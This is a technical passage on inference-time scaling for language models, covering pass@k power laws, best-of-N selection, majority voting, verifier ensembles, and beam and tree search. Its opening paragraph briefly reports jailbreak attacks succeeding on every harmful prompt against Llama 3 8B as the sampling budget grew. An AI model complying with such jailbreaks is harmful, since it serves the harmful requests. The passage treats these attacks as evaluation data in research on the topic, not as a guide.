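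Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average can arise only from a density of this form. They checked the theory on 128 competition mathematics problems and on 159 jailbreaking prompts, which try to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem or prompt, while the average failure rate fell as a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception on the jailbreaking prompts. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

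No finite benchmark follows a power law indefinitely as the number of samples $k$ grows. Let $p$ be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. Once $k$ is well past $1/p$ for the hardest solvable problem, the failure rate on solvable problems falls exponentially with $k$. Problems with $p = 0$ stay unsolved at any budget.

The tail of hard problems also affects how to divide a budget among many problems. Meir and colleagues report that $\alpha$ is commonly below 1, which makes the average number of draws needed to solve a randomly chosen problem infinite. Drawing on each problem until it is solved therefore eventually gets stuck on a very hard one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this strategy solves only ten times as many problems with a hundred times the budget. Meir and colleagues instead give each problem one draw, remove it if the draw succeeds, and otherwise send it to the back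 of the queue. With a large enough pool, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. They prove that switching after every draw beats any longer interval, because a failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

### Large Language Monkeys

Much of this theory is based on an experiment in *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). They drew up to 10,000 responses per problem in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, using models that are now long out of date. They also made 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs where fixes are checked by running the project's own unit tests.

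| Task | Model | One draw | Many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 draws) |
| MATH, competition problems | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 draws) |
| CodeContests, programming contests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 draws) |

On SWE-bench Lite, a weaker model with 250 attempts beat the best system at the time, which solved 43% of the problems in one attempt. But every model in the Pythia family scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 attempts, possibly because the family's training data contained little code.

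The Pythia-160M figure may be inflated by lucky guesses. The model is tiny, but it gets ten thousand draws, and a response on MATH counts as correct if its final answer matches, whatever the reasoning.

Repeated sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for \$10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for \$51. When Brown and colleagues fixed the amount of computation, Llama-3-8B covered more problems than Llama-3-70B on three of four benchmarks, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. A small model's low price doesn't help on problems it has almost no chance of solving.

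### Predicting larger budgets

Brown and colleagues fitted the curve $\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a k^b)$ to their results, which suggests a way to predict pass@10,000 without drawing 10,000 samples. The usual procedure is to plot $-\log(\text{pass@}k)$ against $k$ on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this goes wrong. The points on the plot all come from the same draws, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. Worse, a line fitted at small $k$ may capture a trend that doesn't continue at large $k$.

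Suppose the failure rate after $k$ draws is $0.9/k + 0.05/k^{0.2}$. Between 1 and 10 draws it falls from 95% to 12%, mostly because the $0.9/k$ term shrinks. A straight line through those two points on a log-log plot predicts 0.2% failure at 1,000 draws, but the formula gives 1.3% because the slowly shrinking $0.05/k^{0.2}$ term now makes up most of the failure rate.

Kazdan and colleagues model the spread of difficulty directly, by assuming that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They fit it to the number of successes on each problem and compute pass@k from the fitted curve. They also send each new draw to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because telling an easy problem from a very easy one does almost nothing to improve the forecast at large $k$. Across the models and datasets they tried, their forecasts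 were the closest to the pass rates measured with 10,000 real draws per problem, while the straight line sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

Even a good fit depends on an assumption that the data may be unable to test. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, asked what $n$ draws per problem can establish about pass@k for $k > n$, using only the overall distribution of success counts. With $n = 1$, a benchmark where every problem has success probability $p = 0.5$ has an expected score of 50%, and so does one where half the problems have $p = 1$ and the rest have $p = 0$. Their expected pass@2 scores are 75% and 50%, but one draw per problem cannot distinguish them, however many problems are added. In general, $n$ draws per problem determine the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$ across the benchmark, while pass@k depends on powers up to $p^k$.

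Singh and Singh used the 10,000-draw data from Brown and colleagues to compute the range of failure rates at $k = 1{,}000$ that would be consistent with 16 draws per problem and an unlimited supply of problems. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the highest rate was about 2,600 times the lowest. In the narrowest of their four cases, it was 1.5 times the lowest. With 64 draws per problem, the MATH ranges narrowed to around 3%.

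A beta forecast can also be far off. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it understated the remaining failure by a factor of at least 85, under one convention for estimating very small probabilities. The model solved one problem in only 13 of 10,000 draws, but solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. Singh and Singh don't reject such forecasts, but a forecast of pass@1,000 from 16 draws depends largely on the assumed shape of the tail.

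### Best-of-N with graded scores

Many tasks have no right answer, so responses can only be scored as better or worse. The table below shows the expected best score from $N$ draws, in standard deviations above the mean, assuming the model's scores are normally distributed. The last column gives an upper limit on how far best-of-N moves the output away from the model's own distribution.

| $N$ | Expected best score | $\log N - (N-1)/N$ |
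|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.91 |

If scores are normally distributed, going from 10 draws to 100 raises the expected best score by about one standard deviation, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only about 0.7 more. The best score levels off sooner if scores have a hard maximum, and keeps rising for longer if a few draws score extremely high.

The usual measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each response that best-of-N might return, take the logarithm of how many times more probable best-of-N makes it than the model does, then average over what best-of-N actually returns. A short derivation gives the formula in the table:

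1. Replace each score by its quantile $u$, the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. The best of $N$ draws lies below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Its density is therefore $N u^{N-1}$, against a density of 1 for a single draw.
3. The divergence is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1}) = \log N + (N-1)\log u$ under that new density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the result is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

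The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Real models can produce the same response twice, which makes the distance smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. If a model always writes the same response, the distance is zero for any $N$.

The bound holds for every model, prompt and scorer. Best-of-N also can't make any individual response more than $N$ times as probable, because it can return a response only if it appears among the draws. At $N = 1{,}000$, a response with probability one in a billion stays below one in a million. Neither limit guarantees that selection improves the output, because a flawed reward model can favour bad responses, a problem covered in a later section.

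### Voting, and where it stops

When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 draws per problem with Llama-3-8B on MATH, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct draw) rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then used majority voting or a reward model to pick one answer per problem. These methods picked a correct answer for less than half of the problems, and the largest improvement from any of them over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

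With a perfect checker, the success rate equals pass@k. A nearly perfect checker may not be enough on hard problems. If one response in 1,000 is correct and a test suite also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong responses pass for every correct one.

Majority voting needs no scorer. It extracts the final answer from each response and returns the most common one, so it works for tasks with short answers but not for essays. As the number of draws grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often, which raises accuracy on questions where that answer is correct and lowers it on the rest.

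Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.3, makes one particular mistake with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives one of many different wrong answers. A single draw is right 30% of the time. A vote that picks the most common answer from 100 draws is right about one time in nine, and a vote over 1,000 draws is almost never right, although both sets are virtually certain to include a correct answer. If the model made many different mistakes instead of repeating one, the vote would converge on the correct answer as the number of draws grew, even though 70% of them would still be wrong.

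The ceiling of voting on a benchmark is therefore the share of problems where the commonest answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured it on public logs:

| Benchmark and model | One draw | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B, 10,000 draws | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B, 256 draws | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On MATH-500, the accuracy of voting for the most common answer had nearly levelled off after 64 draws. Only 20% of the problems were answered correctly in more than half of the draws, so in most of the vote's successes, the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong answers differed from each other.

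### Correlated draws

It would be natural to blame the plateau on draws that resemble each other. The standard correction for correlated observations comes from survey statistics, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. If the correlation between any two of $n$ observations is $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

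independent ones. As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, no number of observations is worth more than 10 independent ones.

Bay and Yearick found correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between the correctness of two draws on the same benchmark problem. These correlations arise because problems differ in difficulty, so two draws on an easy problem are both likely to be right. They matter when estimating a model's average accuracy. For that estimate, 10,000 draws on one problem provide about as much information as two draws on different problems, so the money is better spent on more problems.

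For a given problem, the draws are almost independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs of 256 draws and estimated the remaining correlation at about 0.0007. Voting stops improving on a problem because the model's most common answer is wrong, and it would stop at the same point even if the draws were perfectly independent.

Because problems differ in difficulty, putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula for a single problem overestimates coverage. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems in 27% of draws. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 draws, but actual coverage was 82.9%.

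Correlated errors do limit the benefit of combining votes from different models. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which the errors of nine language model judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, nine such judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

### Combining weak scorers

A good scorer can do better than the limit of voting, because it can rank a rare answer above a common one. Single reward models are often too unreliable to do this. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, an attempt to build a good scorer from 33 mediocre ones. Some are reward models, and the rest are language models prompted to judge a response.

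It is hard to know which scorers to trust without a large set of graded responses. Weaver turns each score into a yes or no and estimates the scorers' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose that half of the responses are correct, that each of three scorers is equally accurate on right and wrong responses, and that they make their mistakes independently. If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%, the only better-than-chance accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C. When B and C both disagree with A, a majority vote would side with them, but A is more likely to be right, because the odds that A is right are 9 to 1, while those of B and C multiply to only 6 to 1.

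The real system estimates the share of correct responses from a small labelled sample, about 1% of the problems, and discards the worst scorers. With 100 draws per problem from Llama 3.3 70B, the average results on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge were:

| How the response was picked | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First draw | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| One top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
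| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Averaging ten reward models did worse than using one of them, and on two of the four benchmarks it did worse than keeping the first draw. The weights given to the scorers therefore matter more than the number of scorers. Weaver closed most of the gap between voting and a perfect checker, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the generation-verification gap. Weaver still had trouble on a harder set of olympiad problems, where very few draws were correct.

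Those gains require more computation than voting, which needs no scoring. The full set of scorers used about 35 exaFLOPs (35 billion billion arithmetic operations) on the 100 responses to each GPQA Diamond question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues then trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computation for scoring by up to 99.97%. The smaller model is specific to its task, though, so a new kind of problem would first require running the full set of scorers again.

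Good examples can be used to train a scorer, but sometimes it's better to use them to improve the generator. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Somerstep, Raman and colleagues (2026) prove for a toy task of generating bit strings that fine-tuning the generator learns faster when the model can represent the target, and that best-of-N with a trained reward model can be better when it can't.

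### When the right answer turns up once

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, show more precisely where selection fails. They drew 16 responses to each of 441 hard geometry problems from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, trained a scorer to predict whether a response's final answer was correct, and compared several ways of picking from the same draws. The best was a weighted vote, in which responses the scorer rated higher counted for more.

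Going from 8 draws to 16 raised coverage from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the weighted vote's accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%. A plain majority vote reached 33.6% with 16 draws, and taking the single highest-scored response reached 36.5%.

The results depend heavily on how many of the 16 responses have the correct answer:

| Correct answers among 16 draws | Highest score | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
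| One | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Two | 26.6% | 13.5% |
| Three or more | 67.7% | 75.6% |

When only one of the 16 samples is correct, choosing at random would find it 6.25% of the time, and the weighted vote did slightly worse than that. Even with weights, common answers outvote rare ones. Taking the highest-scoring answer avoids this problem but ignores the evidence from repetition, so it does worse when the correct answer is common.

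This also explains why the extra eight draws helped so little. If a problem's first correct answer appears between the ninth and sixteenth draws, the pool usually contains only one or two correct answers, and Yue and Qu found that selection mostly fails in such cases.

Some of the coverage may come from responses that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. Yue and Qu took one response with the correct final answer for each of 195 problems and had GPT-5.4 judge the reasoning without access to the answer key. It accepted 12 and rejected 181. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked, but about 12% of the rejections concerned facts that the written problem left open, so the judge may have been too strict. If most of those rejections are right, a scorer looking for sound reasoning would have found few responses to pick.

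### Knowing when to stop

A fixed number of draws wastes computation on easy problems. With a checker, sampling can stop at the first success, subject to a cap. At $p = 0.01$, a cap of 299 still gives a 95% chance of success but uses only 95 draws on average. A majority vote can stop once one answer has a clear lead, which saves draws but doesn't raise the maximum accuracy that voting can reach.

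For graded scores, the quantiles from the earlier derivation give a stopping rule. If the best response so far is at quantile $u$, one more draw improves on it with probability $1-u$, and the average improvement when it does is half the remaining distance, so the expected gain is $(1-u)^2/2$. If a draw is worthwhile only when its expected gain is at least 0.001, sampling should continue until $u$ passes about 0.955, which takes 22 draws on average.

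Drawing one response at a time minimises the number of draws but can keep a user waiting 22 times as long as drawing them side by side. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) compromises by drawing at most two batches. The method draws a first batch, scores it and records how long that took. It draws a second batch only if the expected gain outweighs the predicted computation and waiting time. A slow first batch suggests a busy server, so the method then accepts a lower score. The exact quantile of a new response is unknown, so a regression trained on other prompts estimates it.

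This method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N at a lower combined cost in simulations on a benchmark of human preferences. Accounting for the measured delay saved at least as much as a fixed threshold, and more when waiting times varied a lot. Jacobson and colleagues simulated the waiting times, so the savings on a real server are unknown.

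## When does searching step by step beat sampling whole responses?

Best-of-N writes every response to the end, even when the first mistake comes early. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps, the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, and a single wrong step ruins the solution. A whole response is correct with probability $0.5^{20}$, or about once in a million. If a perfect checker tests each step as soon as it is written, the model can retry a wrong step before continuing. Each step takes two attempts on average, so a correct solution takes about 40 sampled steps. Sampling whole responses takes about 21 million, because it needs about a million responses of 20 steps each.

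More generally, let a solution have $L$ steps, each right with probability $p$, and let the checker look after every $m$ steps. The model then redraws blocks of $m$ steps. There are $L/m$ blocks, each takes $1/p^m$ attempts on average, and each attempt costs $m$ step draws, so the expected cost is

$$\frac{L}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{p^m} \cdot m = \frac{L}{p^m}.$$

With 20 steps and $p = 0.5$, this gives:

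| Steps between checks | Expected step draws |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 5 | 640 |
| 10 | 20,480 |
| 20 (only at the end) | about 21 million |

A single extra check halfway through cuts the cost by a factor of about 1,000.

Searching step by step helps most when many moderately hard steps all have to go right. It helps little when every step is easy. With $p = 0.99$, a whole draw succeeds 82% of the time, and checking every step only lowers the expected number of step draws from 24 to 20. The benefit is also limited when one step is very hard and the rest are certain. If the model gets one key step right with probability 0.001 and never errs elsewhere, sampling whole responses takes an expected 20,000 step draws, and checking each step takes about 1,000.

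The argument holds only if a checker can judge a step before the solution is complete. This is hard because a "right" step here means one from which the model can still reach a solution. A proof assistant rejects invalid steps, but it accepts valid steps even when the model can't reach a proof from them.

It also assumes that the model can't repair a mistake later. Suppose the model eventually notices and fixes 90% of its wrong steps. Each step then ends up right with probability 0.95, and a whole draw succeeds 36% of the time. Getting a correct response from whole draws then takes about 56 step draws plus the text of the repairs, compared with 40 for step checking, so step checking loses most of its advantage.

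### Beam search over reasoning steps

Few tasks have a perfect step checker, so search usually relies on a process reward model instead. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, trained one for competition mathematics. They had the language model finish each sampled solution several times from every step, recorded how often the final answer was right, and trained the process reward model to predict that fraction. Its score therefore estimates how likely the language model is to succeed from a given step, which is close to what the arithmetic requires.

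The first scorer, trained on a public set of human labels for individual steps, was easy to exploit, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and the solutions it had to score came from Google's PaLM 2.

Their beam search has a budget of $N$ partial solutions and tries $m$ continuations of each one it keeps:

1. Draw $N$ first steps.
2. Score every partial solution with the process reward model.
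3. Keep the $N/m$ with the highest scores.
4. Draw $m$ next steps for each of those, which brings the number back to $N$.
5. Repeat from the second step until the solutions end, for at most 40 rounds.
6. Choose the final answer by a weighted vote, with the scores of the finished solutions as weights.

With $N = 16$ and $m = 4$, the search ranks 16 partial solutions in each round and continues with the top 4, even if all 16 are wrong.

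Keeping several partial solutions protects against bad luck as well as bad scores. If the scores in the 20-step example were perfect, a search that kept one partial solution and tried four continuations at each step would find a right step 94% of the time, and all 20 steps would succeed with probability $0.9375^{20} \approx 0.28$. A search that kept four partial solutions and tried four continuations of each would succeed about 99.9% of the time, but it would sample 320 steps instead of 80.

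Lookahead search is meant to improve the scores. Before scoring a step, it has the model greedily write up to a few more steps, then gives the original step the score at the end of that continuation. A mistake that isn't visible yet may show up two steps later. Looking $d$ steps ahead multiplies the computation by $d + 1$.

### Tree search

Beam search never returns to a partial solution it has dropped. Monte Carlo tree search keeps all of them in a tree, where each node is a partial solution and each branch adds one step. For every node it stores the number of visits and the average value those visits produced. One round has four parts:

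1. **Selection.** Start at the prompt and move down the tree, choosing a branch at each node by a rule that weighs good results against few visits.
2. **Expansion.** On reaching a node with untried continuations, have the model write a new next step and add it to the tree.
3. **Evaluation.** Estimate the value of the new partial solution, either with a process reward model or by finishing the solution and checking the answer.
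4. **Back-up.** Add that value to the average of every node on the path back to the prompt.

A common selection rule takes the branch with the highest

$$\bar v + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_{\text{parent}}}{n}},$$

where $\bar v$ is the branch's average value, $n$ is its number of visits, $n_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the node above, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.

Suppose there are two possible first steps and $c = 1$. Step A has an average of 0.5 after 8 visits, and step B has an average of 0.4 after 2. The rule scores A at 1.04 and B at 1.47, so the search tries B, even though B has the lower average. If the next two visits to B both fail, B's average drops to 0.2 and its score to 0.99, while A's score rises to 1.06, so the search returns to A.

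Later results can change the rating of an early step, which beam search doesn't allow. But the search takes longer, because each round has to wait for the results of earlier rounds.

Snell and colleagues describe their lookahead search as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search with the exploration removed. They argue that exploration mainly helps a system learn a scorer, and theirs was already trained. But exploration also protects against a scorer's mistakes, because it sends the search back to steps that were scored too low. Their results for lookahead search are therefore weak evidence about full tree search.

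### The 2024 comparison by difficulty

Snell and colleagues compared these methods on 500 competition problems from MATH, with budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. Their language model is long out of date, but the experiment shows how difficulty affects the result. They sampled 2,048 solutions to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by how often the model was right. Best-of-N and beam search used the same process reward model and final weighted vote, so they differed only in how they produced candidates.

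At small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worse than either at the same budget. The groups differed a good deal:

| Problems | Beam search against best-of-N |
|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | Beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew; best-of-N did not |
| Third and fourth groups | Beam search was consistently better |
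| Hardest group | No method made much progress |

Differences in how often the model produces correct steps and correct whole solutions could explain this pattern. On easy problems, sampled whole responses are often correct, so selecting steps adds little and can do harm when the scorer is wrong. For example, beam search found some high-scoring solutions that ended in repetitive filler steps and others that stopped after one or two steps. On moderately hard problems, correct whole solutions are rare, but correct steps are common enough for step-by-step search to find. On the hardest problems, the model probably almost never proposes some necessary step, and choosing among its proposals can't fix that.

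Choosing the better method for each difficulty group with a budget of 16 draws nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. However, this comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty. Each estimate used 2,048 draws, eight times the largest budget in the comparison. Estimating difficulty without the correct answers still required scoring the same 2,048 draws. A practical system would need a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

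### Coverage per token and per response

He and colleagues give a mathematical version of the case for search. They study beam search that prunes by the model's own probability, and they measure how hard a correct response is to find in two ways. If its tokens are $a_1^*, \dots, a_L^*$, then

$$C_t = \frac{1}{p(a_t^* \mid a_1^*, \dots, a_{t-1}^*, x)}, \qquad C_{\max} = \max_t C_t, \qquad \overline{C} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} C_t.$$

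$C_t$ is the average number of attempts needed to draw the correct token at position $t$, $C_{\max}$ is the largest $C_t$, and $\overline{C}$ is the average number of whole draws needed to get the full response. With 20 tokens of probability 0.5 each, $C_{\max}$ is 2 and $\overline{C}$ is about a million. With one token of probability 0.001 and the rest certain, both are 1,000. The beam search results for finding the response depend on $C_{\max}$, while comparable results for best-of-N depend on $\overline{C}$, which can grow exponentially with length.

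Plain beam search can overestimate the probabilities of wrong tokens because it has to estimate the model's probabilities from $n$ token draws at each prefix. Suppose the correct first token has probability 0.01, and the remaining 0.99 is spread over so many tokens that none of them comes up twice. In 600 draws, the correct token appears about 6 times and nearly 600 wrong tokens appear once each. Each of those wrong tokens gets an estimated probability of 1/600, far above its true value.

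Suppose the correct second token also has probability 0.01, while each wrong first token has only two continuations, each with probability 0.5. The correct two-token prefix then has an estimated probability of about 0.0001. Each prefix that starts with a wrong token has about $0.5/600 \approx 0.0008$, so wrong prefixes fill the beam and the search drops the correct one.

The correct prefix has the higher estimate only if $1/C^2$ is above $1/(2n)$, so $n$ must grow with the square of $C$. He et al. prove that in an example of this kind, plain beam search with $n \le C^2/16$ loses the correct response at least half the time, for any beam width from 2 to $n/2$.

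The proof assumes that $C$ is at least 50 and far below the fourth root of the vocabulary size. The vocabulary must therefore have far more than $50^4$, or 6.25 million, tokens, while real models have tens or hundreds of thousands. The exact bound doesn't apply to an ordinary model's tokens, although estimates for rare tokens can still be inflated to a lesser degree.

The remedy is to drop rare tokens before ranking the rest. In theory, the cutoff should be just below the correct token's probability, but nobody knows that probability in advance. The practical method drops any token that appears less than 0.3 times as often as the most frequent token at that prefix. In the example above, the correct token appears 6 times, so the cutoff is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and every wrong token that appears once is dropped.

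With this filter, the number of draws that suffices at each prefix is nearly proportional to $C_{\max}$ instead of its square, and it grows with the square of the response length. For the 20-token response with $C_{\max} = 2$, about 9,600 draws per prefix are enough to keep the chance of filtering out a correct token below 5%. With a beam of width 2, the search uses about 370,000 token draws in total. Sampling whole responses takes about 63 million token draws for a 95% chance of producing the response. The figures for the search are upper limits from a proof, so it may need far fewer draws.

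Finding the response isn't enough, because a reward model must then choose it from the final beam. The theorem accounts for this with an extra loss of up to roughly

$$2\sqrt{\overline{C}\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error on the language model's ordinary draws. The exponential quantity $\overline{C}$ is back, and neither a wider beam nor more draws reduces this term. A reward model can be accurate on ordinary draws and still badly misjudge a response that appears once in a million draws. Beam search is designed to bring such responses to the surface. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, $\overline{C} = 100$ and $\epsilon^2 = 0.01$, so the term is 2. The loss can never exceed 1, which means the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

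### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem has a condition that matters more than its constants. Write $s_t^*$ for the first $t$ tokens of the correct response and $s_t$ for any other prefix of the same length. He and colleagues require a constant $\kappa > 0$ such that, at every length,

$$\frac{1}{t} \log \frac{p(s_t^* \mid x)}{p(s_t \mid x)} \ge \kappa.$$

In words, every correct prefix must be at least $e^{\kappa t}$ times as probable as every rival of the same length.

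If this condition holds, greedy decoding with exact probabilities finds the correct response. The condition makes the correct first token the most probable one, so greedy decoding picks it. At each later step, the condition also makes the correct prefix more probable than any prefix that differs from it only in the last token, so greedy decoding picks the correct token again. This takes one pass and needs no beam, filter or reward model. The only difficulty under this condition is estimating the probabilities by sampling tokens.

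The condition also becomes stricter as the response gets longer. With $\kappa = 0.05$, the correct token must be about 148 times as probable as any alternative at position 100, and about 22,000 times at position 200. Ordinary variation in wording easily violates this. If a solution could continue with either "so" or "therefore" at position 100, and the model gives each a probability of 0.4, the condition fails even if both versions are correct, because prefixes of other correct responses also count as alternatives.

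He and colleagues show that a condition of this kind is necessary. In their example, the correct response has probability 1/8 and a wrong one has 7/8. A beam of width 1 loses the correct response at least three quarters of the time, no matter how many tokens it draws.

They also give a weaker version of the condition that covers more interesting cases. With beam width $k$, up to $k - 1$ rivals at each length may violate the original condition, provided that the reward model selects the final output. Beam search can then succeed where greedy decoding fails. In this report's first tree, for example, a beam of width 2 kept the second most probable first token. But a long solution can have thousands of equally good phrasings, so a practical beam may still be too narrow.

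### Experiments with the filtered beam

Most of the experiments by He and colleagues use a simulator with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, in which the correct response is always the most probable one. The filtered beam did best when a sampled response was correct 1% of the time, and the gap between methods narrowed at 5% and 30%. In another test, the model picked the correct token with an average probability of 0.8, and response length increased from 2 to 40 tokens. At 40 tokens, a sampled response is correct about once in 7,500 attempts. Best-of-N and voting became much less accurate as responses got longer, while beam search stayed fairly accurate. These results confirm the arithmetic when the most probable response is correct, but they can't show how often that is true for real models.

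A test with a real model used Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 500 problems that each ask for the product of two 4-by-4 integer matrices. The budgets were nearly equal, counted in tokens drawn:

| Method | Accuracy | Token draws (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 30.4% | 16.8 |
| Best-of-N | 33.2% | 16.8 |
| Plain beam search, width 2 | 37.2% | 18.6 |
| Filtered beam search, width 2 | 38.8% | 16.2 |

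This task suits step-by-step search unusually well because it consists of many small calculations with little freedom in wording, and one wrong number spoils the result. Even so, the lead over best-of-N is only 5.6 points, and with 500 problems each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The 1.6-point difference between the two beam searches is too small to mean much.

Wider beams raised accuracy further, to 51.2% at width 4 and 55.0% at width 8 with the best filter setting for each. But they also used more computation, and He and colleagues give no best-of-N results at the larger budgets. Too strict a filter, with a cutoff of 0.9 times the highest frequency, lowered accuracy to about 30% at every width.

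If the model runs locally, all 12 draws at a prefix can come from a single run, so beam search needs only about a twelfth of the computation you would estimate from its token count.

### Wider beams on current reasoning benchmarks

Results differ for larger models on harder problems. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested open models with up to 235 billion parameters on three recent AIME contests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Widening the beam never brought a lasting gain. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply beyond a beam width of 2. It fell less for models without special training in reasoning, and it levelled off or fell for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

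They also compared a beam of width 8 with a majority vote over 8 draws. In each cell below, beam search comes first and voting second:

| Model | Tokens generated (thousands) | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.8 / 32.0 | 73.3% / 80.0% | 71.7% / 72.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 107 / 106 | 76.7% / 83.3% | 68.2% / 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.9 / 89.6 | 83.3% / 90.0% | 69.2% / 69.2% |
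| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 33.1 / 35.8 | 33.3% / 83.3% | 66.7% / 70.7% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points is a difference of two problems. But across seven models and four test sets, beam search lost 24 of the 28 comparisons, tied 2 and won 2.

The beam search kept partial responses with high probability under the model, without a process reward model to score the steps. The results are therefore evidence against using probability to guide search on these problems, in line with the earlier evidence on bad modes, but they don't show what a good step scorer could do. They also suggest that the strict condition in He and colleagues' theorem fails here, since greedy decoding would otherwise solve every problem.

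### Search inside a response

Reasoning models already do a kind of search within a single response. They try an approach, detect a contradiction, and go back to try another. They check their own steps, and the discarded attempts stay in the text, where later steps can use them.

If a model repairs most of its own mistakes, an outside search probably helps less, because fewer whole responses fail from one early error, as in the example where repairs raised the success rate to 36%. An outside search can also discard a response just before the model corrects itself. A scorer that rates each step on whether it is correct will often make this mistake. A scorer that predicts the final outcome, like the process reward model of Snell and colleagues, can in principle allow for later repairs if its training solutions contained them.

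Agarwal and colleagues found that wider beams also failed to help models without reasoning training, so backtracking can't fully explain their results. A proper test would use the same step scorer on similar models with and without backtracking.

Their data on response length give some indication of how useful a model's own search is. For problems where a model had written both short and long responses, they compared the accuracy of the two. On the harder half of the problems, it was:

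| Model | Short responses | Long responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 51% | 20% |

Long responses were much more accurate than short ones for Qwen3-32B but less accurate for DeepSeek-R1. On the easier half, short responses were more accurate for every model. A model may write more because it is searching productively or because it is making no progress, so these figures don't show that forcing a model to write more would help. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how they were trained.

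### Tasks where mistakes are permanent

Tasks in which an agent acts in an environment come closer to meeting the assumptions behind the arithmetic. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them. A push that seems to bring a box closer to its target can leave it permanently stuck against a wall. The game also provides a score after each move, so a search can compare positions before the game ends.

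*TSR* (Trajectory-Search Rollouts; Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) used search in such environments to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely. The usual method draws rollouts independently. TSR uses best-of-N or beam search to build better rollouts, and the trained model then works without search.

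The beam search tracks two partial rollouts. At each turn it samples four candidate actions in total, executes them in copies of the environment, scores the results and keeps the two best. This requires an environment that software can copy or reset, such as a simulation. It doesn't work for placing orders on a real shopping website, because the agent can't try two orders and undo the worse one.

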